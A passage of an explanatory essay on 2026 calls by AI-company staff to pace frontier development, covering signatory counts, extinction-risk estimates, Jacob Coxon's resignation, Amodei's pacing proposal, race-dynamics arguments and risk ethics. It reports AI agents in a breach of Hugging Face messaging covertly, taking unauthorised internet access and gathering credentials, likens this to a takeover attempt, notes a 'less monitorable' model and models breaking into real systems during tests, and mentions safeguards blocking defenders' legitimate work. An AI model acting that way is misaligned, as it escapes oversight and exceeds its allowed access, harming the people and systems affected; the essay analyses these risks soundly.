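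Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that 1,134 people had signed by the end of the first day. The count was 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote the next day, and SmarterX reports that it later passed 1,300. Besides Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, the signatories included four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. SmarterX also lists DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously absent.

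OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement showed the need for such tools. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when CNN published *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Altman said in a podcast released the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He also called the breach the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and said OpenAI had stopped training the model involved (Semafor).

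### How many staff agreed, and on what

About 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by the first evening, according to a rough estimate by Andrew Trask that Mowshowitz reproduced. Trask divided the number of signatories by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because it includes signatories from all of Google but appears to count only DeepMind's staff. The staff totals also include many people in sales, recruitment and other jobs who may never have formed a view on automated research. The share among senior researchers is likely to be higher, but nobody has published a reliable figure.

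Some people may have been concerned but not signed because they did not see the statement that evening, disliked its wording, or worried about their jobs. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, or nearly a quarter, withheld their names, compared with almost half of the 13 signatories in 2024. Signing had become easier, especially at Anthropic, where staff were adding their names to their chief executive's. Anthropic staff supplied almost half of the signatures, so the turnout may partly reflect what people thought their employer would welcome.

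Some of the signatories held very different views. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow a "deadly race" in order to survive.

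Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, had a much milder slowdown in mind. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes him as saying that most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. The more than one thousand signatures therefore show support for governments preparing a way to slow AI down, but not for actually slowing it, let alone for the view that it will probably kill everyone.

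### The numbers people give for catastrophe

Some staff have given much stronger warnings than the statement did. In autumn 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI systems' capabilities and motivations, published video interviews at frominside.ai with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda, the only current employee to sign the 2024 letter by name, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called ridiculously high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance to a coin toss.

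The interviews are useful testimony, but the people interviewed are not a representative sample. According to SMARTmania's Czech-language report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are over-represented. Palisade says the same on the site. It had released 12 of its 22 filmed interviews, none of them with a current Anthropic employee.

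Estimates given elsewhere are equally hard to combine, and their average would have no clear meaning. Drake Thomas of Anthropic gave roughly 40% to an outcome about as bad as extinction or worse, and warned that his numbers changed from day to day. Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, gave 25% in an interview with Shapira, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, though he believes technical alignment work is going better than expected. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) put the chance of AI taking control at close to even if people built the technology as fast and as easily as they could.

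AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The 1,489 respondents gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18%, to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Only about a tenth of those invited answered, so worried people may be over-represented here too, and the survey predates the events of 2026. Even so, Nanda's "at least 10%" is an ordinary view among AI researchers, while Irving's estimate is far above the median.

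This agreement makes it hard to dismiss the insiders as an isolated group with strange beliefs. But it also suggests that access to unreleased models has given them no special ability to predict extinction, because researchers who had mostly not seen those models reached similar figures nearly two years earlier. If secret evidence were driving the insiders' estimates, one might expect the two groups' figures to differ more.

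### The case against the alarm

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected to the pessimism behind the statement. According to Semafor, he argued in The Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions" and was surprised by how much doom there was in the debate. His argument deserves consideration despite his commercial interests. If AI becomes as powerful as the signatories expect, whoever controls the pace of its development will hold enormous power and could abuse it. Spreading the technology widely would give other people some means of resisting them.

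The Hugging Face breach provided some evidence for his side. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* reported that prominent industry figures had joined forces to defend open-weight models after the incident.

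But wide access also means many more people must keep such agents contained, and OpenAI failed to do so with far more money and expertise than most of them will have. Zuckerberg's objection is mainly about who should control the technology, and it gives no reason to doubt that staff are right about how the models behave. By the first evening, 62 of his employees had signed the statement.

A more suspicious explanation is that companies use alarm as marketing, because saying a product could end the world makes it seem powerful. OpenAI's first statement about the breach gives this some support, since it described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to the company's models. According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind herself said in her frominside.ai interview that people should absolutely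 distrust what she says because an AI company pays her.

Marketing, though, is a poor explanation for the whole episode. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the police, so OpenAI did not choose when the attack became public. OpenAI then admitted that it had missed the warning signs, and it delayed its most advanced training runs.

Critics also suspect that leading companies want rules that shut out their rivals. Slower progress would suit companies already at the frontier, and rich firms can most easily meet expensive testing requirements. The signatories can answer that pacing would bind their own employers first, but this is only a partial answer because the statement doesn't define the tools, and a badly designed system could protect the incumbents. The suspicion is a good reason to examine any specific proposal closely, though it has no bearing on whether 700 agents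 attacked Hugging Face.

Safety jobs attract people who are already worried, which is a more serious problem for the forecasts. Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk, so he has reason to think both that the risk is large and that his work helps. Staff have also influenced one another through months of discussion, so their forecasts are not independent. The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report, describes office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners at which employees of rival companies discussed the danger. When Jacob Coxon resigned that September, an Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat, "It’s what we’ve all been saying."

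Selection also works in the other direction, since people who find the risk intolerable may refuse to join a frontier company or leave it. Those who stay have salaries and shares that depend on the work continuing. Beyond safety teams, the signatories include people who train the largest models, recruiters and sales staff. Zhao and Chen, who lead research at Meta and OpenAI, are responsible for making the models more capable, so a bias towards safety work cannot easily explain their signatures.

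### Reports of what happened and predictions of what will

Most of these objections apply to forecasts. A claim that AI has a 10% or 50% chance of killing everyone depends on judgement, which a person's temperament, friends and employer can all affect. Ten years without a catastrophe would be compatible with both figures, so waiting will not soon settle which is right. Outsiders should compare such a number with the estimates of other informed people, including those who disagree.

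When an employee says that agents have been communicating in secret or that managers left out a test, logs or documents can usually show whether the claim is true. Once someone has checked, the employee's motives matter much less. The unnamed employee who told Time that related incidents had been going on for a while might have been exaggerating, but OpenAI's own timeline confirmed unauthorised messages and internet access from May. A single report that can be checked this way deserves an investigation, even if it comes from someone whose wider predictions seem absurd.

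Christiano argues that the Hugging Face breach followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, he says, were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. His comparison is an inference, and the investigation offers some evidence against it, since Greenblatt reported that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some of OpenAI's findings support the comparison. The company found that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one training run, and that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials for the group.

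Investigators cannot verify a takeover before it happens, but when agents next escape, they can look for the two elements Christiano identified as missing. They would need to read the agents' reasoning, as METR and Redwood did in August, but this may become harder. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable". According to Blumenthal, safety researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on for the Hugging Face investigation, warned that technical changes in Astra could make such an investigation harder to repeat.

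## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the argument for staying in the race

On 8 September 2026, five days after OpenAI released Astra, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he had chosen Anthropic for its reputation on safety and had moved to safety research only a week before he quit. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that he was leaving the industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

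Coxon criticised the two companies for different reasons. At OpenAI, he wrote, many staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. Anthropic's staff understood the danger well, he wrote, but felt compelled to race because they believed someone less careful would otherwise get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and said that nobody should launch it from a private company's internal chat. His charge against Anthropic is in one way harder to answer, because staff who have not understood a risk can learn about it, but Anthropic's, by his account, already understood it and decided to go on.

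Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, and that he had heard "the same people express fear privately", according to The Free Press Journal. Outsiders have no record of those conversations, but his colleagues could have contradicted him, and several instead supported his account. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to others, in a message The Irish Times printed. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

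In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the label of whistleblower because he gave away no company secrets. He did not claim to have witnessed misconduct, so his posts gave an investigator very little to look into. They are good evidence of what people at the two companies believe, but much weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct.

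Coxon does not seem to have spoken out for money. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and he still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had also just accused. Some supporters of faster AI development saw a coordinated campaign for rules that would favour the largest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. They helped spread his posts, but that does not show that they wrote the posts or that the posts were false.

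The size of Coxon's audience is also poor evidence for his claims. Jan Leike's similar posts about OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, against more than 100 million for Coxon's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes part of the difference to timing, because American opinion had turned against data centres earlier in the year. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

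### The reply from inside Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, replied within about a day that "Jacob is correct here" and estimated the chance of extinction at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it.

The remark about the plan deserves more attention than the percentage, because whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence is a present fact rather than a forecast, and it falls within his job. He had nothing obvious to gain by saying that his own employer had no plan, and Anthropic could have refuted him by publishing one. The company may still be doing a good deal of useful research, since it can make progress on a problem before it knows how to solve it.

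Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, also backed Coxon's account. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier, called it "broadly accurate". Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future, and he condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. Huang sells the hardware that AI companies train their models on, so he too has an interest in the pace of development. His objection is reasonable when applied to the percentages, which vary widely, but it does not address Hubinger's admission about the plan.

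### Amodei's essay

Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, though he expected progress to still seem fast. One reason he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because recursive self-improvement was beginning, at Anthropic and elsewhere.

His other reason was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, hundreds of times the threshold for a catastrophe in California's SB 53. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the breach had happened to it.

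When others proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei saw little sense in it because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still called a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", partly because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he believed that an extra year or two, if spent on alignment research, could greatly reduce the risk.

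His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company hosts embedded evaluators who check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. Finally, democratic governments try to reach a mutually verifiable agreement with authoritarian ones. By pacing, he means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He does not mean halting training.

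Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once. That is a real concession, but it does not in itself slow development, because evaluators can verify a limit on the pace of development only after someone has set one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, and pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf replied in a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. A delay would not have made any model safer, but it would have required Anthropic to give something up, which calling for a joint slowdown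 did not.

### What the other companies said and did

Sam Altman agreed the same day and said that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared a July interview in which he had suggested that rival companies review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed to the "right path forward". *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Hassabis linked it to his own July proposal for an industry-wide body to test frontier models before release. All three men endorsed a slower pace, but they favoured ways of inspecting models, none of which sets the pace of development.

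OpenAI had already slowed some of its work because of the July breach. It paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, then released the model to a limited group of users at the start of September. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-September while the company put new safeguards in place. Later that month, it shelved a model it had planned to release in October. These decisions delayed OpenAI while its rivals kept working, so they are better evidence of restraint than Altman's post. But the two-week pause was much shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain.

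Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". In the week Coxon left, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. It later hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. A contract that large gives Accenture a reason not to offend Anthropic.

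### The case for staying

The reasoning that Coxon rejected is not peculiar to Anthropic, and many thoughtful people accept it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Other companies and countries will build powerful AI whether or not any one company takes part.
2. A careful company at the front lowers the risk, because it handles its own models better and its example improves the conduct of others.
3. If the careful company leaves, it loses that influence, and less careful developers take its place.
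4. A company that takes the danger seriously should therefore stay in the race.

Amodei calls the second step a "race to the top", and he has some evidence that it works. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him on Anthropic's recruitment. When candidates join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A more public example of one company copying another is OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, made the same day as Anthropic's.

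Some invented numbers show both the force of the argument and its limits. They are purely illustrative and do not estimate the real risk.

| What the companies do | Illustrative chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The careful company leaves and the others race on | 15% |
| The careful company stays and everyone races | 12% |
| All the companies slow down together | 5% |

The careful company, deciding alone, can choose only between a 15% risk if it leaves the race and a 12% risk if it stays. On these figures it is right to stay, because doing so lowers the risk by three percentage points. Lowering the risk to 5% depends on the other companies too. If the careful company slowed down alone, it would lose its place at the front, and the risk would move back towards 15%.

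Its rivals face much the same choice. Each believes it is more careful than whoever would replace it, so each stays in the race, and everyone ends up with a 12% risk although all the companies would prefer 5%. This can happen even if nobody is greedy or indifferent to the danger. Stanciuc therefore called the companies' position a trap rather than hypocrisy.

On the same figures, a joint slowdown would cut the risk by seven points, more than twice what the careful company achieves by staying. A company that believed those figures should be willing to give up some of its lead to make a joint slowdown more likely. Quitting outright is harder to justify. Even if a joint slowdown were impossible while the company stayed, its departure would need a better than 30% chance of shocking the others into one before the expected risk fell below 12%, and few companies could count on that.

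### When staying makes things worse

The 12% in the example combines two effects. The company's good practices might take five points off the original 15%, for instance, while the extra competition it creates adds two. If the competition added seven points instead, the total would be 17%, and the company would do better to leave, even though its safety work was just as good.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's example leads other companies to copy its safety practices, but also to race harder towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he finds even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. The state of the competition gives his view some support. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If Alberto is right, others may well eventually build what Anthropic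 builds, but they might do so considerably later. Anthropic would then be helping to set the pace of development, and could not treat that pace as outside its influence.

Both effects are hard to measure. The company can see its own safety work in detail but not how the pressure it puts on rivals affects their decisions, so it is likely to overestimate the good it does by staying. It may also underestimate how careful its rivals are. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. If the others are about as careful as the company that fears them, its departure would make little difference and the 15% is too high.

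A company can also stay in the race without leading it. Mowshowitz points out that, as Amodei admits, a company can set a good example from second place or a tie for first. This matters because much of the danger comes from the pressure to be first.

A further weakness, and to my mind the most serious, is that the argument never tells a company when to stop.

The argument for staying in the race only compares staying with leaving. If the risk of catastrophe rose to 50% if the company stayed and 53% if it left, the same reasoning would still favour staying, as it would have at every earlier stage.

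In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to any picture of AI as a throw of dice with fixed odds, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology. The example is compatible with this view, since its three figures differ only because the companies behave differently. The view also makes the companies more responsible for the result, because they cannot blame bad luck for a risk that their own choices created.

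### What stands in the way of a joint slowdown

American antitrust law is the most immediate obstacle to a pact to slow down. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and such a pact can look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds only partial protection in existing exceptions such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the legal risk of some joint research. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of an antitrust investigation might deter companies even from joint safety testing and other plainly beneficial work. By June 2026, Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thought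 the law might prevent it.

In his essay, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing companies could discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Altman replied the next day that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or legislation. Both positions make sense because they concern different actions. A company can admit evaluators, publish its standards or postpone its own training run without an agreement with competitors. In the worked example, however, only a joint slowdown lowers the risk to 5%, and companies that privately agreed to one could violate antitrust law.

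*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, and The American Conservative predicts a cartel of incumbents. These critics have reason to worry about an exemption that lets the leading companies write the terms in private. A law avoids much of this problem, because companies that obey the same public rule do not need to make a deal with one another. Amodei's essay describes regulation of all American frontier companies as the most effective method of pacing. Such a law could still burden newcomers, but legislators can exempt small companies, as California did with the revenue threshold in SB 53.

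Chinese developers are harder to bring in. If American companies slowed down alone, they could do so only for about as long as their lead lasted, unless they were willing to lose it. Amodei argues that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills aimed at doing so, including one on chip security. Neither government welcomed his essay. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", while China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". Coxon was optimistic about agreements between American companies but did not think the world was on track to avoid a global race. He said preventing one might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

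The planned share offerings add to the pressure. Anthropic was preparing to describe a potential market of $30 trillion, and investors who buy shares on that prospect will expect the company to grow quickly. Holland & Knight lists directors' duties to their company among the legal risks of a pacing agreement, and the more shareholders a company has, the more people may sue over a costly delay. A company that wants to reserve the right to slow down would do well to say so plainly before it sells the shares.

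### Leaving, or using the leverage of staying

A safety researcher faces a smaller version of the company's choice. She may reason that she should stay because someone less worried would take her job, and sometimes she will be right. Hubinger's admission carried weight because he was still in charge of the work he described, and he can still influence that work. But if every worried employee reasons this way, the company keeps all the staff it needs to go on racing.

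Leaving is most useful when it lets a person do something they could not do at the company. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Benton, who thought AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", left to work on independent evaluations. Coxon's departure did little to slow Anthropic directly, since it employed many other researchers, but it prompted colleagues to speak and came days before the leaders' declarations. He cannot take all the credit for those declarations, because the Hugging Face breach and months of internal discussion had already helped lead to them.

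Staff have more power when they act together. On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The Irish Times reported that it aims to create "stronger safeguards" and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin acknowledged that people at AI companies might be wondering whether they should leave too, and encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

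Researchers have that leverage because the companies need a small number of skilled people. Amodei says rivals change their practices when a few candidates turn them down. If so, a company should take notice when a large part of its research team says what would make them leave. A company can fairly easily replace one researcher who threatens to resign over a skipped test, but not fifty, and a group that size can ask for something specific, such as a published limit on how much of its own research the company lets AI systems carry out unsupervised.

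Staff can also refuse particular work without resigning. Coxon ended his posts by asking researchers whether they were prepared to launch advanced reinforcement-learning runs without fully understanding the resulting systems. Managers would learn of a refusal to launch such a run before it began, while they could still change it.

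## What a company owes when its own staff warn of catastrophe

An employee who refuses to launch a training run, or resigns as Coxon did, is telling her managers that the work endangers other people. Often they already thought so. Her warning may give the company new duties, or it may only stop the company from claiming ignorance. To decide which, we first need to establish what the company already owed to everyone outside it.

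### Exposing people to risks they have not accepted

A surgeon may take a 2% risk of killing a patient who has agreed to an operation, but she may not impose the same risk on a visitor in the waiting room. Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for raising another person's chance of harm, whether or not the harm happens. An AI company's investors have accepted some danger, and its customers have at least agreed to its terms of service. But a system that escaped human control could also kill people who never accepted any risk, such as a farmer in Bolivia who has never used a chatbot.

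A Stockholm University research summary credits Robert Nozick with first bringing risk into the theory of rights. He saw that a flat prohibition on imposing risk would not work, because almost every ordinary activity would violate it. Driving to the shops, for example, slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die. Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two solutions. One is to treat only risks above a certain size as violations, and the other is to let people override the right as long as they compensate anyone they harm. Holm finds serious practical difficulties with both, and thinks the problem looks fatal until someone explains where the threshold lies. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, is more hopeful and proposes principles that also take into account the rights of the people who impose the risks.

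Compensation is a poor remedy for a catastrophe, and after human extinction there would be no one left to pay or receive it. Hayenhjelm argues in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to impose a risk of damage that no one could realistically repair. Anthropic has acknowledged that its technology might cause such damage. In the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, published on 26 October 2026, it warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

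The law of negligence shows more clearly what a warning does. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a man built a hayrick near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him over five weeks that it might catch fire, and he replied that he would "chance it". The rick caught fire, and the fire spread to the cottages. His lawyers argued that he had followed his own best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence. He had a duty to stack his hay safely even before anyone warned him, but the warnings made it much harder to believe that a prudent man would have taken the same risk.

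American judges often measure the care a person owes with a formula that Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A person is careless if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Amodei put the possible damage from a runaway botnet at hundreds of billions of dollars. If one company's models had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $100 billion loss, the expected loss would be $100 million, and the company would be careless to refuse a $50 million precaution that removed the danger. Hand also held, in a 1932 case about tugs without working radios, that a whole industry may be less careful than it should be, so a company cannot defend itself just by showing that its rivals take no more care.

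Hand's formula requires a probability, and nobody has a good one for AI catastrophe. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes the legal philosopher John Oberdiek's criticism of the two usual ways of finding one. If the probability is whatever the person taking the risk believes, an executive who sincerely thinks the danger is tiny does nothing wrong, however much evidence he has ignored. If it is the frequency of similar past events, the answer depends on which events count as similar. AI could be grouped with earlier technologies that frightened people, which humanity survived, or with the arrival of a more capable species, which has gone badly for many other species. An outsider can still judge how a company responds to the evidence it has, including warnings from its staff.

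### A threshold borrowed from nuclear power

Regulators cannot wait for philosophers to agree on a threshold. In 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals for nuclear power plants. One goal limits the risk that a reactor accident will promptly kill an average person living within a mile of the plant. That risk should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the commissioners thought this low enough that people living nearby would have no special reason to worry about the plant.

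White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, calculates one thousandth of an American's yearly risk of accidental death. The NRC has put that risk at 5 in 10,000, an estimate from the 1970s, when road accidents made up about half of it. One thousandth of that is 5 in 10 million, or 1 in 2 million a year.

Several of the researchers who have spoken out put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. If the chance is 10% within a decade, spread evenly, it is about 1% a year. That is also each person's yearly risk of dying this way, because extinction would kill everybody. If the staff have exaggerated the risk a thousandfold, it is about 1 in 100,000 a year.

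| Source of risk | Yearly chance of death for one person |
|---|---|
| Staff forecast of 10% within a decade | 1 in 100 |
| All accidents, on the NRC's estimate | 1 in 2,000 |
| Staff forecast divided by 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nuclear safety goal | 1 in 2 million |

Even the discounted forecast is 20 times the nuclear goal. Meeting the goal would require dividing the undiscounted forecast by 20,000, which amounts to believing that the chance of extinction from AI in the next ten years is below 1 in 200,000. White notes that accidental deaths had risen to 6.8 in 10,000 by 2022, largely because of drug overdoses, but using that rate would still leave the discounted forecast about 15 times too high.

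Someone can therefore think that worried staff overestimate the risk a thousandfold and still conclude that AI is far more dangerous than Americans would accept from a nuclear plant. An executive who dismisses the danger as too small to matter needs to be extremely confident about a question on which well-informed people disagree widely.

The comparison cannot show that the forecast is right. Engineers estimate the risk from a reactor by working through sequences of failures in a machine they understand. Even so, the NRC's advisory committee wrote in 1987 of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". Nobody has a comparable model of an AI takeover, and the thousandfold discount is just a generous round number. The commissioners also did not make their goal a legal limit. They said a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, and they did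 not want the goal alone to decide whether a plant got its licence.

The forecast also covers all AI developers combined, while the nuclear goal applies to one plant. A single company might be responsible for a tenth of the risk or a hundredth. If Anthropic is right that its presence makes its rivals more careful, its share could be negative.

The comparison also makes the AI companies look better than they should, because the goal concerns one person's risk. It treats an accident that kills ten people and one that kills eight billion as equally bad if each person's chance of dying is the same. In 1980 the advisory committee proposed giving extra weight to accidents with many early deaths, but the 1986 goals include no such weighting and no figures for contaminated land or wider damage to society.

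Nuclear regulators long expected operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the limit. In 2026 the NRC proposed dropping that principle and relying on its dose limits, arguing that the principle added cost without measurably improving safety. AI companies cannot yet make the same argument because they have no agreed limit to rely on.

### What the company knew, and who could have told it

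A company has a duty not to endanger strangers, whether or not its staff raise concerns. A warning from staff could add to that duty for four reasons: the company now knows of the danger, only an insider could have told it, it has made promises about exactly this situation, and no outside body can check.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both acknowledged the general danger long before Coxon resigned, so they could not have claimed ignorance even without another general warning. A company learns much more from a specific one. If an employee reports that someone left out a test, or that agents are using an unauthorised message board, managers can no longer treat the danger as something that might arise one day in somebody else's system.

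Companies can also know things that their leaders do not. American law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. Before the Hugging Face breach, one OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised messages, but the people who let the tests resume had not. Legally, OpenAI may well have known about those messages as soon as that team did. It would also be morally odd if a company could stay innocent by being badly organised. A company that employs people to look for danger therefore owes it to the public to make sure their findings reach the person who can stop the test.

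When only an insider could have given a warning, the company also cannot leave it to others to investigate. When many people know of a danger, each can reasonably hope that another will act, but only a frontier company has access to its unreleased models. If one of its researchers says that a model has deceived its monitor, no newspaper or university can repeat the experiment, so nobody will check the claim unless the company does.

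This reasoning applies much more strongly to reports than to forecasts, because outside researchers make similar forecasts without seeing the secret models. It also weakens as outsiders gain access. An embedded evaluator who can read the same logs as an employee takes over part of the duty, provided the company gives her access to the relevant logs.

### Promises and admissions

OpenAI made the most explicit promise. In its 2018 Charter, the company said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning it should act for humanity's benefit as a trustee acts for a child. It also promised to stop competing and start helping if a careful project with similar values comes close to building AGI first. Former OpenAI engineer Anish Tondwalkar called this "stop-and-assist clause" an important assurance, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT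 maker*.

Staff took such language seriously because executives encouraged them to. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and later co-wrote the right-to-warn letter, told NBC Los Angeles that its leaders had repeatedly emphasised this duty and described it as legally binding. He was protesting in April 2025 against a plan to end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI's business. The company replied that the change would help the public benefit from AI. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, was more struck that OpenAI had already been able to back away from its promise of computing power for safety research while under nonprofit control.

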